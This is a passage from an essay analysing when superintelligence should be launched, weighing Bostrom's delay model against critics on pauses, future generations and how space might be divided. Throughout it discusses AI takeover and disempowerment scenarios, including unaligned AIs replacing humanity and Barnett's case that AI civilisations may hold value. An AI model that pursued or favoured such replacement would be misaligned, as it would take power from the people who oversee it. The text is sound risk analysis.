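| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 31 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

The paper gives 14.3 years for the top right-hand case, but the formula gives about 31, as a commenter found by recomputing it. Delays are short both when safety improves quickly, because the work is soon done, and when it improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little.

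About one person in forty dies during each year of waiting, so delay is worthwhile only while a year of research raises the chance of a safe launch by more than about 2.5% of its current value. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) earlier compared the risk of launching with the background risk to humanity as a whole. On that approach, waiting is worthwhile as long as safety improves proportionally faster than the background risk accumulates. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, the yearly improvement needed to justify waiting is 25 times smaller for humanity as a whole than for people alive today. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

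Bostrom calculates that if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay for a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay falls back to zero. He adds that old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to want an early launch than young and comfortable people.

He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the system they are about to launch. He therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing artificial general intelligence quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before fully deploying it. An effective treatment for ageing would justify a longer pause. If such a treatment soon cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%, waiting fifty years would harm existing people no more than waiting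 less than ten years does now.

### What Bostrom's model leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom ignores both future generations and what living people want. He suspects most people would refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

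Jan Kulveit pointed out in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that existing people also want their children to grow up and humanity to continue. Bostrom replied that he wasn't endorsing the narrow view, only working out what one component of a more complicated morality would imply.

The recommendation changes a lot if people care even moderately about future generations. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reran the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for them. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the selfish choice is to wait eight months and expect 1,120 years of life. People who accepted 1,008 years could wait eleven years, which would reduce the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. People who gave up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years in every case the commenter examined.

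That is still far short of Nesov's thousand years, but it may be enough to secure much of the gain in safety. Even a thousand-year delay would lose little of the cosmos, though humanity may not need that long.

Another commenter questioned whether everyone would get the medicine. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. For everyone else, even a small risk of being killed would then not be worth taking. The same concern applies to the one-star future, since the AIs would decide who received treatment.

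### Might a pause last forever?

A short pause could become a permanent ban, which is one way *r* could be large. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrived, people might say "not today". The decision-makers might also always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, after which others with the same preference would have replaced them.

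The type of pause affects this risk. If the leading company stops to do more safety work, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A worldwide ban could last much longer because nobody would be free to continue, and enforcing it might lead towards a global police state. A ban with gaps could be worse for safety, since the work might move to secret programmes or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, so AI might advance explosively once it ended.

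One of Bostrom's readers doubted that a ban would last forever, because totalitarian governments eventually collapse and civilisation would probably rebuild. A government that banned AGI would also lack the tools that might let an institution last for millions of years, but one that paused after building AGI would have them. Bostrom prefers to pause at that later point, which may be good for safety research but may also be when a pause is easiest to make permanent.

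Starting a pause might also be difficult. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* reports Ord's view that the United States and China could plausibly agree not to build superintelligence, because gradual progress would make the dangers visible. Gradual progress seems more likely to expose dangers such as cyberattacks than to expose disempowerment. People who are getting richer and healthier as AIs take over the economy may see nothing that alarms them.

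### Barnett's case against delay

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) accepts that some delays would be worthwhile. He would delay AI for a year to reduce the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not for a decade to reduce it by one point.

Simple arithmetic supports both judgements if only existing people count. About 62 million people die each year, while one percentage point of extinction risk represents 80 million expected deaths among eight billion people. A year's delay therefore has to reduce the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths as it causes. This assumes that AI could prevent nearly all of today's deaths. A reader objected that new drugs take at least seven years to reach patients, but delaying AI by a year would still delay those drugs by a year.

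On the total view, the number of possible future people normally outweighs all of this. Barnett returns to his point that AIs would put their own civilisation in humanity's place, which he calls a "catastrophe of replacement". In the waiting comparison, this means giving the AIs' galaxies some value. If they are worth a fraction *a* of what the same galaxies would be worth under humans, and AIs take whatever humans don't, waiting wins when

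(1 − *d*)(1 − *r*)[(*s* + *g*) + (1 − *s* − *g*)*a*] > *s* + (1 − *s*)*a*.

With the earlier numbers, building now becomes better once *a* exceeds about 27%. If unaligned AIs would recover 25% of the lost value, as Christiano roughly guesses, the two options are almost tied. So on the total view, someone who thinks the AIs would do even moderately well may favour building now, because a failed pause would leave the universe empty of both humans and AIs.

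Barnett also doubts that anyone can predict the effects of a delay over billions of years. If humans would eventually lose control anyway, preventing a takeover now would extend their rule only briefly on a cosmic scale. Denkenberger, a commenter, answered that the stakes would still be astronomical with only a 1% chance of keeping control for good.

That is correct on the total view, but a small chance of success also makes the risks of waiting more important. Suppose *s* is 0.1 and a delay raises it by 0.001. If the AIs' galaxies have no value, the delay is worthwhile only if it adds less than about a 1% risk of never expanding. Barnett is therefore right that supporters of a long pause have to explain what would make humanity's gain permanent.

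Barnett also argues that technologies become safer through use. Engineers made aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia safer by learning from failures, and he thinks AI is improving in the same way. Learning from failure works when people survive it and can still change the design, so the argument is much less reassuring about a permanent loss of power, which would leave humans no second attempt.

### Other ways to secure a share

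Humanity could build superintelligence soon but delay settling space. *How to Make the Future Better* proposes restricting claims on resources beyond Earth, through treaties or decisions by leading countries, especially the United States. The restrictions could ban some kinds of ownership or require several countries to approve each claim. People alive today would get the medicine, and humanity would have time to decide what to do with the galaxies. Delaying settlement by a thousand years would lose the same five-millionth as delaying superintelligence by a thousand years, without the deaths. But the restrictions would work only if the AIs obeyed them, so they would do little good after a takeover.

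*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) accepts that some problems can wait until superintelligence can help solve them. Deciding how to divide space may not be able to wait, because whoever claims the galaxies first might keep them. *Carving up the future* compares the danger to the partition of the Americas. Spain and Portugal divided them by treaty within 15 months of Columbus's return, without maps and before anyone agreed that he had found a new continent. The people who already lived there had no say. An agreement between governments would protect humanity only if humans were still the ones with power when it took effect, as Spain and Portugal were.

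*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* discusses an agreement in which the United States and China each guarantee the other some influence, whoever wins the race to superintelligence. One respondent says that two rival powers in space might fight, threaten each other or waste resources competing, and would prefer them to build one superintelligence together, with each country's values represented in its decisions. That would avoid a race for territory, but a single design mistake could affect everything.

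Others would give people permanent property rights in galaxies, as in *AI 2040: Plan A*. Even *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critique, places that future between the 95th and 99th percentiles of how well things might go. *On Owning Galaxies* rejects the assumption that property rights would survive superintelligence, and mocks the idea that people will trade OpenAI shares for galaxies. Even if the rights survived, people might sell their galaxies before understanding what they were worth. If AIs could buy them, humanity could lose the cosmos through voluntary sales.

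Human enhancement might give people a better chance of keeping up. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest genetically engineering a team of geniuses to guide the world through the transition to superintelligence. The team would take decades to grow up, so this is mostly a plan for what to do during a pause. Uploading might also help, but the first people to upload themselves might gain power over everyone else. They might still lose to AIs that weren't based on a human mind.

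The most direct solution is to build AI that gives human interests real weight, so that it shares the galaxies willingly. But "human interests" could mean the interests of whoever owns the AI. One of Bostrom's critics thinks the powerful are likely to align AI with themselves and then dominate everyone else forever. Under the waiting inequality, that would count as a complete success because humans would hold every galaxy, even if most people would have been better off living around one star under kind AIs.
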